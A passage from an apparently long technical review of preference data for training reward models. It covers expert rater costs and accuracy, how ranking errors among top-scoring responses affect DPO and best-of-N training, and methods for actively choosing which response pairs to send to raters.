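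In Yang and colleagues' study, more experienced lawyers chose the intended better answer less often. The 14 lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose it 74.3% of the time, and the seven with at least 20 years chose it 55.7% of the time. Comparisons did better than rubrics at every level of experience, as Yang and colleagues emphasize, but the advantage fell to five points among the most senior lawyers.

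Senior lawyers may have cared less about thoroughness and more about a usable conclusion, in which case the intended order was the wrong standard for them. They may also have read less carefully. Slower judgments matched the intended order more often than faster ones (70.8% against 64.9%), but the team doesn't report these figures by seniority. With only seven people in the most senior group, a few individuals could account for much of the drop.

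### When the rater knows the subject best

Hwang and colleagues instead varied how well their experts knew the subject of each question. In their near-expert setting, four computer scientists each chose five existing questions in or near their own field. In the deep-expert setting, five experts each wrote five questions about a topic they knew very well, usually from their own research. In both settings, the experts checked reports for relevance, coverage and citations before ranking them overall.

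The LLM judge agreed with the near-experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs and with the deep experts' on 57.3% of 75. Hwang and colleagues infer that the judge can stand in for a general researcher but not for a specialist. With so few pairs, however, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time. The questions also differed between the settings, and the team had to replace one of the six report-writing systems. Agreement had been lower still, at 51.6%, when experts ranked reports on randomly assigned questions, so it did not fall steadily as expertise grew.

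On the more detailed judgments, deep experts agreed with the judge more often than near-experts about which passages were relevant (54.7% against 43.3%) but less often about whether citations fully supported the claims (53.3% against 63.3%). The lower agreement on citations may reflect errors that specialists detect, such as a cited paper showing less than its abstract suggests, or specialists may just demand more evidence.

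Hwang and colleagues found some evidence about standards in a follow-up. They showed the experts 151 cases where the experts had disagreed with the judge about a passage's relevance, along with the judge's reasoning where it was available. Near-experts and deep experts insisted on their own answer about equally often, in 15 to 17% of cases. Deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective, while near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, seemingly because they accepted that they had missed something.

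Only one expert judged each question, so it is unknown whether deep experts would agree with one another. Their priorities did differ. One expert's overall preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. When experts' priorities differ like this, a developer has reason to decide whom the model should serve, since hiring a third specialist would only add another set of priorities.

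### What an expert's verdict costs

On a close pair, the information in a verdict grows with the square of the rater's discrimination, β, so an expert with twice the discrimination of an ordinary rater replaces about four ordinary votes. The two good wine-stain answers are 0.2 points apart, and it takes about 270 votes from ordinary raters (β = 1) or about 67 from experts (β = 2) to get a majority that is right 95% of the time. Experts are therefore cheaper if their verdicts cost less than four times as much as ordinary ones.

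An expert saves fewer votes on easy pairs. With a gap of 2, one expert vote replaces the three ordinary votes needed. The translation rankings from Toral and colleagues suggest an even stronger reason to reserve experts for close pairs. Based on the squared ratios of the score gaps, one professional's judgment was worth about two of the researchers' for Microsoft against Google, and about seven for Microsoft against the human translator.

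The cost of an expert judgment depends on reading time as much as on wages. The data company that recruited most of the lawyers for *JudgmentBench* paid them $100 to $150 an hour. At $125 an hour, a two-minute comparison costs about $4 and a rubric score about $10. The computer science experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues earned about $31 an hour but took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, so each pair cost about $8.

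The lawyers chose the excellent answer 70.3% of the time in the pairs before the length reversal. At that rate, a majority vote that is right 95% of the time takes about 14 votes and costs about $55. But the same data imply that a lawyer would choose the excellent answer only 57.0% of the time if both answers were the same length. An equally reliable majority would then take about 136 votes and cost about $540. Some of the tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, which nobody can read in two minutes, so the money might have been better spent on slower reading than on more votes.

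Popov and colleagues paid their linguists double the control group's hourly wage, and the linguists took 2.6 times as long, so each passage cost about five times as much. By the square rule, the linguists would need about 2.3 times the control group's discrimination to justify the cost. They found 40% more errors than the control group and distinguished eight groups of systems instead of five, but neither figure measures discrimination directly. A developer who needed only a rough ranking might reasonably have chosen the control group.

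Using experts doesn't remove the need for many judgments either. Freitag and colleagues estimated that professionals would have to mark about 950 passages per system for English to German, and about 3,700 for Chinese to English, to produce a ranking close to the one from the full data. WMT now works at a much larger scale. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that 383 annotators marked more than 561,000 errors in the output of 48 systems in the 2026 campaign.

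An automated grader is a cheaper alternative to expert raters. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from many occupations, had experts in each occupation compare pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If all the pairs were equally hard, errors were independent and nobody called ties, an expert would be right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%. By the square rule, one expert verdict would then be worth about two from the grader.

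An automated grader's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a second call to the same grader repeats most of the mistakes of the first. If they were independent, an hour of an expert's time would save only two automated verdicts, and no developer would pay for it. Estimates of how many crowd workers one expert can replace have the same limit. If crowd workers share a preference for literal translations, extra votes from them won't correct it. When a freer translation is only slightly better, one professional without that preference can be a better guide than a hundred crowd workers who have it.

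## How ranking errors among the best responses affect the trained model

Expert raters make fewer errors on close pairs than non-experts do, but they still make some, and a reward model trained on their verdicts adds more. The harm these errors do depends on which responses they affect, because training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, which are often the hardest for raters to rank.

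### Why the top scores count most

The formula that Rafailov and colleagues rearranged to obtain DPO gives the best policy for any reward:

π(y given x) ∝ π_ref(y given x) × e^(r(x, y)/τ)

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. This factor also depends on τ, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. One extra point makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when τ = 1, and 7.4 times as likely when τ = 0.5.

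Suppose the starting model gives five responses to a prompt equally often, and their true scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the reward model scores them correctly and τ = 1, the trained policy gives the best response 64% of the time and the second best 23%, and its average true score rises from 3 to 4.45. If the reward model swaps the scores of the two best responses, the average reaches only 4.05, which is 0.40 lower than with correct scores. If it swaps the two worst instead, the average is 4.43, which is 0.02 lower. With τ = 0.5, which lets the policy move further from the starting model, the reductions are 0.75 and 0.002.

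### The theorem and its assumptions

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version of this result under three assumptions. First, training reaches the policy given by the formula above. Second, the true rewards of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a response's reward is the share of the starting model's responses that it beats. Third, the reward model only reorders responses. It assigns the same set of scores as the true reward would, but a response with true reward r* gets the score f(r*).

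Under these assumptions, the reward model's errors have no effect on how far the policy moves from the starting model, which depends only on τ. They do affect the policy's win rate, the chance that one of its responses beats one from the starting model:

win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/τ) du / [τ(e^(1/τ) − 1)]

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the response that the reward model scored u. The win rate is therefore an average of true rewards, with weights that rise exponentially with those scores. The formula gives these win rates when the reward model reverses part of the ranking and gets the rest right. The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the policy's probabilities have changed.

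| τ | Distance from starting model | All correct | Top tenth reversed | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed | All but the top tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 59.5% | 89.8% | 64.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 95.0% | 92.3% | 55.0% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 98.0% | 91.9% | 52.0% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99.0% | 91.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to be accurate mainly on the high-reward tail, the small share of possible responses that are the policy's best. The last column supports this. A reward model that reverses the bottom nine tenths of the ranking trains a poor policy at first, but by a distance of 2.9 the policy is within a point of the best possible.

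How far the win rate falls depends on how much of the top of the ranking is wrong. By their formula, if the reward model reverses the top share c, the win rate approaches 1 − c as training continues. With the top tenth reversed, it peaks at about 92.5% and then sinks towards 90%. That loss is real but too small to fit their claim that the win rate collapses when the top of the ranking is wrong. With the top half reversed, it peaks at about 63% and falls back to 50%, no better than the starting model.

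A complete reversal is also an extreme error, because raters would need a shared bias to produce it, such as a preference for longer responses when the best ones are shorter. Raters who see no difference among the best responses would order them at random, which does exactly half as much harm as reversing them. At the largest distance in the table, a randomly ordered top tenth gives a win rate of 95%, compared with 91% for a reversed one.

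### Rubrics refined on strong responses

Training a reward model on the high-reward tail requires examples from it, which the starting model rarely produces. Zhang and colleagues used examples from stronger models to improve rubrics. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked which criteria a response met, and the response's reward was the weighted share of criteria it met.

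To refine a rubric, the team showed GPT-4.1 two responses and had it turn the differences between them into new or sharper criteria. In one example, two answers to a medical question identified a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric added a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, among other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

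The team compared rubrics refined on "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with rubrics refined on "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most diverse version, they drew the responses from 16 leading models. They measured how often each set of rubrics preferred the same response as GPT-4.1, which stood in for true quality. The strong pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the weak pairs from its base version. Finally, they trained the base model on each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained models' responses with those from Qwen3-8B.

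| Rubrics | Agreement on strong pairs | Agreement on weak pairs | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
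| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The 40.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing because the team counted ties as errors. GPT-4.1 had to pick a winner, but the rubrics could give both responses the same score. If the initial rubrics did no worse than chance when the two scores differed, at least 19% of the strong pairs were ties. The lawyers' rubrics in *JudgmentBench* had a similar problem, since most criteria gave close answers the same points.

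The rise from 40.3% to 49.2% may not reflect better judgment, because breaking the ties at random would have been enough to produce it. The training results are better evidence, because random differences in reward would not steer a policy towards better responses. The fairest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because the amount of data is the same. The good pair improved agreement more on weak responses, while the great pair improved it more on strong ones and gave the higher win rate in all three domains. On another set of general prompts, from Arena, the two were almost level at 32.8% and 33.1%.

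GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and served as the final judge. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that disagreement between two models would not obscure the effect of refinement. The win rates therefore show how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences, including any mistaken ones. Two benchmarks with criteria written by experts provide a more independent check. Replacing the initial rubrics with the most refined ones raised the score from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench and from 0.269 to 0.302 on the finance part of PRBench. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

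The same strong responses were much less useful as ordinary comparisons. In the health domain, the team also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on GPT-4.1's verdicts. The trained policy won 26.8% of the time with pairs from its own starting model, but only 22.4% with pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also gave a lower HealthBench score (0.280 against 0.304). Using both kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged.

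Zhang and colleagues think the reward model learned superficial features of the stronger model's writing. Alternatively, the two Gemini responses in each pair may have been so close in quality that the verdicts carried little information. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the Gemini pairs differed from the others in both respects. The team also notes that other developers have trained good reward models on strong responses using far more data, up to 20 million samples.

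### When the highest score goes to a wrong answer

Developers can also favour the highest scores without any training by using best-of-N selection, where they sample N responses to a prompt and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends only on how true quality varies with a response's rank, and that a larger N puts more weight on the top ranks. With N = 64, 47% of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores.

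Whether a larger N eventually does harm depends on the reward model's largest errors. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality has an upper limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, the selected response keeps getting better on average as N grows. If very large errors are more common than under a bell curve, the highest scores may eventually carry no information about quality, so selection does no better than a random pick. Selection can do worse than random if the errors are larger for bad responses than for good ones.

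To see how often this happens in practice, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks where a program can check whether an answer is right, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct less often than the answers as a whole. For three of those six reward models, the highest-scoring of the 32 programs was correct 8 to 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random.

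Serious errors in the tail were therefore uncommon in these data, and finding them did not require a special test of the tail. Gui and colleagues used their tail measure to predict where limiting N would help, and it scored 0.983 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy over all the answers scored 0.972. The reward models that failed at the top in these data were usually poor overall as well, though in principle a model can be accurate overall and wrong at the top.

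Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Right answers usually have the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers often vary more. The averages matter most when N is small, while the spread matters most when N is large. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the top wrong answer catches up at roughly

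N* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. On a set of school mathematics problems, one reward model gave right answers an average of 4.2 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and wrong answers an average of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 2.3. The formula puts the crossover at about 280 samples, though these averages pool many problems and the crossover for any one problem could be very different.

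In 71% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, right answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the larger spread. More sampling still usually improved overall accuracy. With the same reward model, accuracy over all the problems rose from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3% at N = 8,192, but it fell from 15.8% to 3.7% on the problems where more sampling did harm. The researchers selected those problems because accuracy fell on them, so a fall is expected, but its size shows that wrong answers can receive nearly all the top scores.

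### How fast the policy learns

The exponential formula describes where training would end if it continued until the policy could improve no further. Developers usually stop much earlier, so the path that training takes also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the family of methods that most developers use to train a policy against a reward model. In the simplest case, where responses share no features, the push on each response equals its current probability times its score minus the policy's average score.

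Suppose the policy gives an excellent response 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it 1 point above average. The policy gives a fairly good response 50% of the time, and that response scores 0.1 above average. Training pushes the policy towards each response in proportion to its probability times its score above average. This product is 0.01 for the excellent response and 0.05 for the fairly good one, so the policy at first moves mostly towards the fairly good one. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall around such a response for an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start.

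Some ranking errors do little harm. If the reward model gives a response the wrong score but the score is still below the policy's starting average, the policy will generally not move towards that response. An error on a very improbable response also has little effect, at least for a limited amount of training. Other errors help. In a simulation where the best response earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, the policy got stuck on the mediocre response. When the researchers lowered that response's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The policy is less likely to get stuck when the two responses are similar, as two excellent answers about the same wine stain would be, because learning one then helps it learn the other.

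These results are consistent with the theorem but qualify it. Errors in ranking the highest-reward responses become important once the policy produces such responses fairly often, which happens late in training or when the starting model is already strong. Shang and colleagues used their analysis to build a measure of accuracy that ignores errors likely to be harmless. In tests with 13 reward models and four small language models, this measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

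Training can also be slow with a reward model that ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy gradient is slow when the rewards of the policy's likely responses are close together. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

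In one experiment, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward functions, using a separate reward model as the measure of true quality. One reward function ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, but their variances were between 0.31 and 0.63. True quality improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward function than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, an ordinary reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, however, the policies trained on ordinary reward models stopped improving sooner, and their true quality sometimes fell.

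When all of a policy's responses are excellent, an accurate reward model would give them nearly equal scores, and learning would slow down. Developers can speed up learning by scaling up the score differences, and common training algorithms do something similar by rescaling rewards within a batch. But this also enlarges the reward model's errors. When most of the remaining variance in scores comes from error, faster learning moves the policy in the wrong direction.

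### Whether excellent responses need an order

A policy may gain little from learning to order responses that are all excellent. The theorem can't be used to test this, because it replaces quality with rank. Moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile counts as nine points of win rate, whether or not users would notice the improvement.

In the five-response example, swapping the two best responses does much less harm if they are nearly equal. Suppose the true scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.2, with τ = 1. Swapping the top two then lowers the model's average true score by 0.016 points, about half as much as swapping the bottom two. With a weaker penalty, swapping the top two again does more harm than swapping the bottom two, but the loss can never exceed the 0.2 points that separate the two best responses.

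*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that ranking equally good responses can even do harm. One of its examples is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several correct answers. One widely used reward model gave a score of −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Farah's score was slightly lower than that of a player who had won nothing. On a benchmark with many such questions, four reward models ranked right answers above wrong ones 93 to 99% of the time but gave equally good answers similar scores only 35 to 45% of the time.

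The theorem's third assumption excludes this kind of error, since a reward that depends only on true quality gives equally good responses the same score. In practice, their scores can differ, and the policy can learn a style from the differences. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs in which 80% of the verdicts favoured the correct response. The other 20% compared two responses that were equally correct or equally wrong, and favoured hedged language. A policy trained on the model's scores filled its answers with words such as "possibly" and got worse at the task. When only 10% of the pairs were of this second kind, performance still declined, though less obviously. Forced choices between equally good responses could have the same effect if raters consistently decide them by tone.

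Their remedy is to treat scores as equal when the reward model is too uncertain to distinguish them. They score each response four times, randomly switching off a small part of the network each time, and use the variation to sort responses into groups. Every response in a group gets the same reward. Across 24 comparisons with ordinary training, grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 and never significantly worse. However, one large drop did not count as significant because there were only three runs. In that comparison, a single failed run lowered the average score on a mathematics test from 51.6 to 33.4.

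Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by reshaping the rewards. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes a curve that penalizes low scores heavily and flattens once a response is satisfactory. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier transformation that reduced the exploitation of reward errors, with the largest reduction among high-scoring responses.

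The reply is convincing for the laundry question, where a policy loses almost nothing by settling on either of two good answers. It is much weaker for code or proofs, where two responses can both look excellent although one is wrong. Grouping doesn't help if the reward model fails to detect the error, and it can treat the two responses as equal even if the model does detect it. For one of the four reward models, grouping raised the share of equally good answers with similar scores from 41% to 79%, but cut the share of right answers ranked above wrong ones from 97% to 83%. Before treating high-scoring responses as equal, a developer therefore needs some evidence that they are equally good, for example from running tests on the code or having an expert check a sample of the proofs.

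## Choosing pairs by how much their verdicts would teach

An expert's verdict can cost several dollars, while a language model can write another response for almost nothing. Developers can therefore generate far more pairs than raters will ever judge. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs. In active selection, developers choose which pairs to send to raters by how much they expect to learn from each verdict.

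Active selection usually works as a loop. The developer samples several responses to each prompt in a set and uses the current reward model to estimate their scores and how uncertain those estimates are. A selection rule picks a batch of pairs, and raters judge them. The developer retrains the reward model on all the verdicts so far and starts the next round. Selection rules differ mainly in which pairs count as informative.

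### Open outcomes and real differences

Fisher information came up earlier as a measure of how precisely verdicts can determine the gap between two particular responses. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has judged, so the unknown quantities here are the weights it gives to different features. Take a model with only two features, where a response's score is w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness. Let v₁ and v₂ be the differences between two responses on these features. The quality gap is then w₁v₁ + w₂v₂, and the chance p of preferring the first response is σ of that gap. The Fisher information from a set of verdicts is now a matrix:

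I = Σ p(1 − p) v vᵀ

The sum runs over all judged pairs. For each pair, v vᵀ is the outer product of the feature difference with itself, a two-by-two matrix with v₁² and v₂² on the diagonal and v₁v₂ off it. As Shen and colleagues point out, a pair adds much to this sum only if its outcome is uncertain enough to make p(1 − p) large and its two responses differ enough in their features to make v large.

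The table shows four pairs for raters who give both features a weight of 1. The last column is the sum of the two diagonal entries, a rough measure of the information in one verdict.

| Pair | Difference in clarity | Difference in completeness | Quality gap | Chance of preferring the first | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 50% | 0.005 |
| Excellent against poor | 3 | 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.044 |
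| Clear against complete | 3 | −3 | 0 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Somewhat better on both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.21 |

The near-copies have the most uncertain outcome possible, but they differ so little that the verdict provides almost no information about either weight. The excellent and poor responses differ a great deal, but the winner is already known. The third pair, a clear but brief answer against a thorough but muddled one, is about 100 times as informative as the second and 900 times as informative as the first. Two excellent responses can therefore be very informative to compare if they are excellent in different ways.

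If one response is simply a better version of the other, a moderate gap is most informative. Widening the difference increases v but makes the outcome more predictable, so information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where raters pick the better response 92% of the time. Near-ties are best for measuring the gap itself, but they reveal little about the weight behind it if the responses barely differ.

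### D-optimal design

Despite the pair's high score, verdicts on the clear-against-complete pair measure only the difference between the weights raters give to clarity and completeness. Raters would split evenly on it whether they cared a lot about both features or about neither, so even a hundred verdicts would leave the sum of the weights unknown.

D-optimal design, a method from classical experimental statistics, addresses this by choosing the batch of pairs whose information matrix has the largest determinant. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. Two verdicts on the clear-against-complete pair give a determinant of zero, because they leave one combination of the weights completely unknown. Replacing the second verdict with one on the excellent-against-poor pair raises the determinant to 0.20, and using the somewhat-better pair instead raises it to 0.94. The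 somewhat-better pair is the best addition even though it provides only about a twentieth as much information by itself.

Real reward models are neural networks with thousands of features. Shen and colleagues treat the values entering the network's last layer as the features and use the current model's predictions for p. Because there are too many possible batches to check, they start with every candidate pair included, calculate for each pair how much the determinant would change if that pair counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. A second version also counts the verdicts already collected, so that each new batch covers what earlier ones missed.

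The experiments compared eight rules using responses from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and prompts from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, a rule picked 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, and the verdicts came from an existing reward model. The two D-optimal versions produced the most accurate rankings of 500 responses per test prompt and the best choices of a single response, and their results varied less between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped. Learning was faster under every rule when a pair could combine responses to different prompts, though a human rater might struggle to compare a good poem with a good recipe.

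### Uncertainty that more verdicts can reduce

A simpler rule is to send raters the pairs where the reward model gives each response closest to a 50% chance of being preferred. But the prediction may be close to 50% either because the model hasn't seen enough data or because raters are evenly split.

An ensemble can help distinguish these cases. Suppose a developer trains four copies of a reward model's final layers from different random starting points. For one pair, two copies give response A a 90% chance of winning and the other two give it 10%. For another pair, all four say 50%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but a verdict on the first is strong evidence against two of the copies and provides 0.53 bits of information about which are right. A verdict on the second pair provides none. Collecting more verdicts can reduce the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

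Agreement within an ensemble doesn't prove that a pair is a near-tie. If none of the copies can detect a subtle mistake in a proof, all of them may predict 50%, and the rule will skip the pair. A mathematician could still settle it, even though a less expert judge's verdict might be mostly noise.

Noise can change which rule works best. In simulated school marking, Jayasinghe and colleagues found that a rule based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability, recovered rankings best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, a rule designed to separate the items' estimated qualities relative to their uncertainty did better. They also note a concern from real marking schemes that choosing pairs based on earlier results can make the final ranking look more reliable than it is. They choose some pairs at random to guarantee that their own estimates eventually converge.

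### Aiming at near-ties

D-optimal design is meant to reduce uncertainty about all the weights together. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes verdicts if the aim is to learn which response in each pair is better. Suppose the estimated gap is 2 ± 1 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.3 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the better response is already clear. The second range includes zero, so either response could be the better one.

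Their rule scores each pair by subtracting the size of the estimated gap from its margin of error, then picks the pair with the highest score. The first pair scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the second 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the second goes to a rater. Once a pair's range no longer includes zero, its score becomes negative and the rule moves on to other pairs.

Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many verdicts in a simple case where each pair tests a different feature. Suppose there are 100 pairs, of which 99 have a gap of 1 and the last has a gap of 0.1. A rule that always picks the pair with the widest range keeps collecting verdicts on all 100 until the last is settled, so it needs on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000. Their rule stops collecting verdicts on the 99 easy pairs early, so it needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

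They tested the rule on the same Anthropic data, training a simple linear reward model on features from a 2-billion-parameter model. The rule chose 50 pairs at a time, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. Reward models trained on its pairs predicted held-out human verdicts more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other rules. D-optimal design improved quickly at first and then stalled, while choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and caught up later. The near-tie rule's reward models also picked better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two other reward models, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

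A second experiment shows the danger of choosing only the closest pairs. Zhao and Jun simulated 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and gave all the hard pairs almost the same feature difference. The rule that always chose the smallest estimated gap collected most of its verdicts on the hard pairs, which gave little information about the other features. After 20,000 verdicts, it was much worse than every other method, including random choice, at identifying the better response across the 100 pairs. Zhao and Jun's own method did best, though in this test they used a more elaborate version that plans a whole batch at once.

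The goal in their theory is to get every pair right, which is hard when all the responses are strong. The rule will keep choosing a pair with a gap of 0.01, even though the policy loses almost nothing by preferring the wrong response. A developer could avoid this waste by dropping a pair once the whole range for its gap falls within a small tolerance of zero.

Another problem is that the theory assumes a constant β, so raters become less accurate on closer pairs only because the gap is smaller. If β also falls from 1 to 0.3 on hard pairs, a verdict on a near-tie carries only about a fifth as much information about the gap as a verdict on a pair with a gap of 2 where β is still 1. Below the noise floor, the rule can also reach the wrong answer. If raters share a strong enough preference for length, the range for the gap eventually excludes zero on the wrong side, and the rule stops choosing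 that pair.

The test on Anthropic's data would not reveal such a mistake, because the same kinds of raters labeled both the training pairs and the test pairs. Each pair also had a single fixed verdict, so no rule could obtain a second verdict on a close pair.

### Choosing pairs for their effect on the policy

The rules so far aim at an accurate reward model, but developers care more about the policy they train. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead choose the pairs that should bring a policy trained with DPO closest to the best one available. With n verdicts, they show that the policy's expected shortfall is roughly proportional to

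tr(F Σ⁻¹) / n

where tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix Σ is the average of v vᵀ over the chosen pairs, with v now measuring how much each of the policy's parameters affects the gap that DPO infers between the two responses. The matrix F measures how much each parameter affects the policy's response probabilities. An error in a parameter that hardly affects what the policy writes therefore adds little to the shortfall.

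Suppose F is 1 for a parameter that controls clarity and 0.04 for one that controls completeness, and each comparison tests only one of them. If half the comparisons test each, the trace is 1/0.5 + 0.04/0.5 = 2.08. If five sixths test clarity, it falls to 1.44. The even split would need about 1,440 verdicts to match the uneven split with 1,000. D-optimal design would produce the even split if the outcomes were equally uncertain, because it does not account for how the policy will use the weights.

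Han and colleagues prove that, for a given choice of pairs, no way of training on the verdicts can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor, provided the policy meets certain conditions. Developers can apply the method before they have any verdicts, which suits annotation projects that send out one large batch. They must calculate F and Σ from the starting model, and the guarantee weakens as the best policy gets further from that model. The formula has no p(1 − p) term, so the method neither favours nor avoids pairs with uncertain outcomes.

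In simulations where all the rewards were close together, this method did nearly as well as one that knew the best policy in advance. Choosing pairs evenly worked less well, though it improved with more verdicts. Sampling responses in proportion to the starting model's probabilities did badly and hardly improved with more verdicts, so a model's most likely responses are not necessarily the most informative ones to compare. This is worrying because people commonly collect preferences in a similar way, by sampling two responses from a model and asking which is better.

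They then trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using prompts from the IMDb review site and a sentiment classifier as the measure of quality. In one experiment, the method chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In another, it chose one of the 28 possible pairs from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. In both, the policy gained more reward for the same distance from the starting model than it did when trained on the first 175 prompts or the first two responses to each prompt, respectively.

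The last test used Anthropic's data and Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The method chose 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's responses with ones that human raters had preferred. At all three levels of randomness tested, policies trained on the chosen pairs won more often than policies trained on the same number of pairs taken from the start of the file. Those baseline pairs weren't a random sample, and the data include comparisons about both helpfulness and harmlessness. If the file groups them by type, some of the gain could come from a better mix of the two.

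### A tenfold gain in a large simulation

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model using 200,000 varied prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicted the outcome of every possible pair. A simulated rater then judged the pair on which the networks' predictions differed most. After every 64 verdicts, the team updated the reward model and the policy.

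In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The networks disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral.", where a verdict would help show which reading of the comment is right.

With fewer than 20,000 verdicts, this method matched an ordinary approach that used 200,000. The ordinary approach took all its responses from the starting model, trained a reward model on the verdicts and only then trained the policy. The tenfold gain therefore comes from both better selection and continual updating, which let the new method compare responses from an improving policy. Continual updating with random pairs also did better than the ordinary approach, and adding selection by disagreement improved the results further.

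Asghari and colleagues predict that the gain would reach a thousandfold with a million verdicts. That prediction is much less certain than the tenfold gain, because they extended the ordinary method's curve to a billion verdicts, 5,000 times as many as they had tested.

The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn its scores for two responses into a preference probability, then sampled a verdict from that probability, so it made more errors on closer pairs, as people do. But all its verdicts came from one fixed set of scores, so it didn't represent raters who have conflicting tastes or who switch to a shortcut when two responses look alike. The gain with human raters could be smaller, especially once the policy's best responses differ too little for them to judge reliably.

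### When random choice works as well

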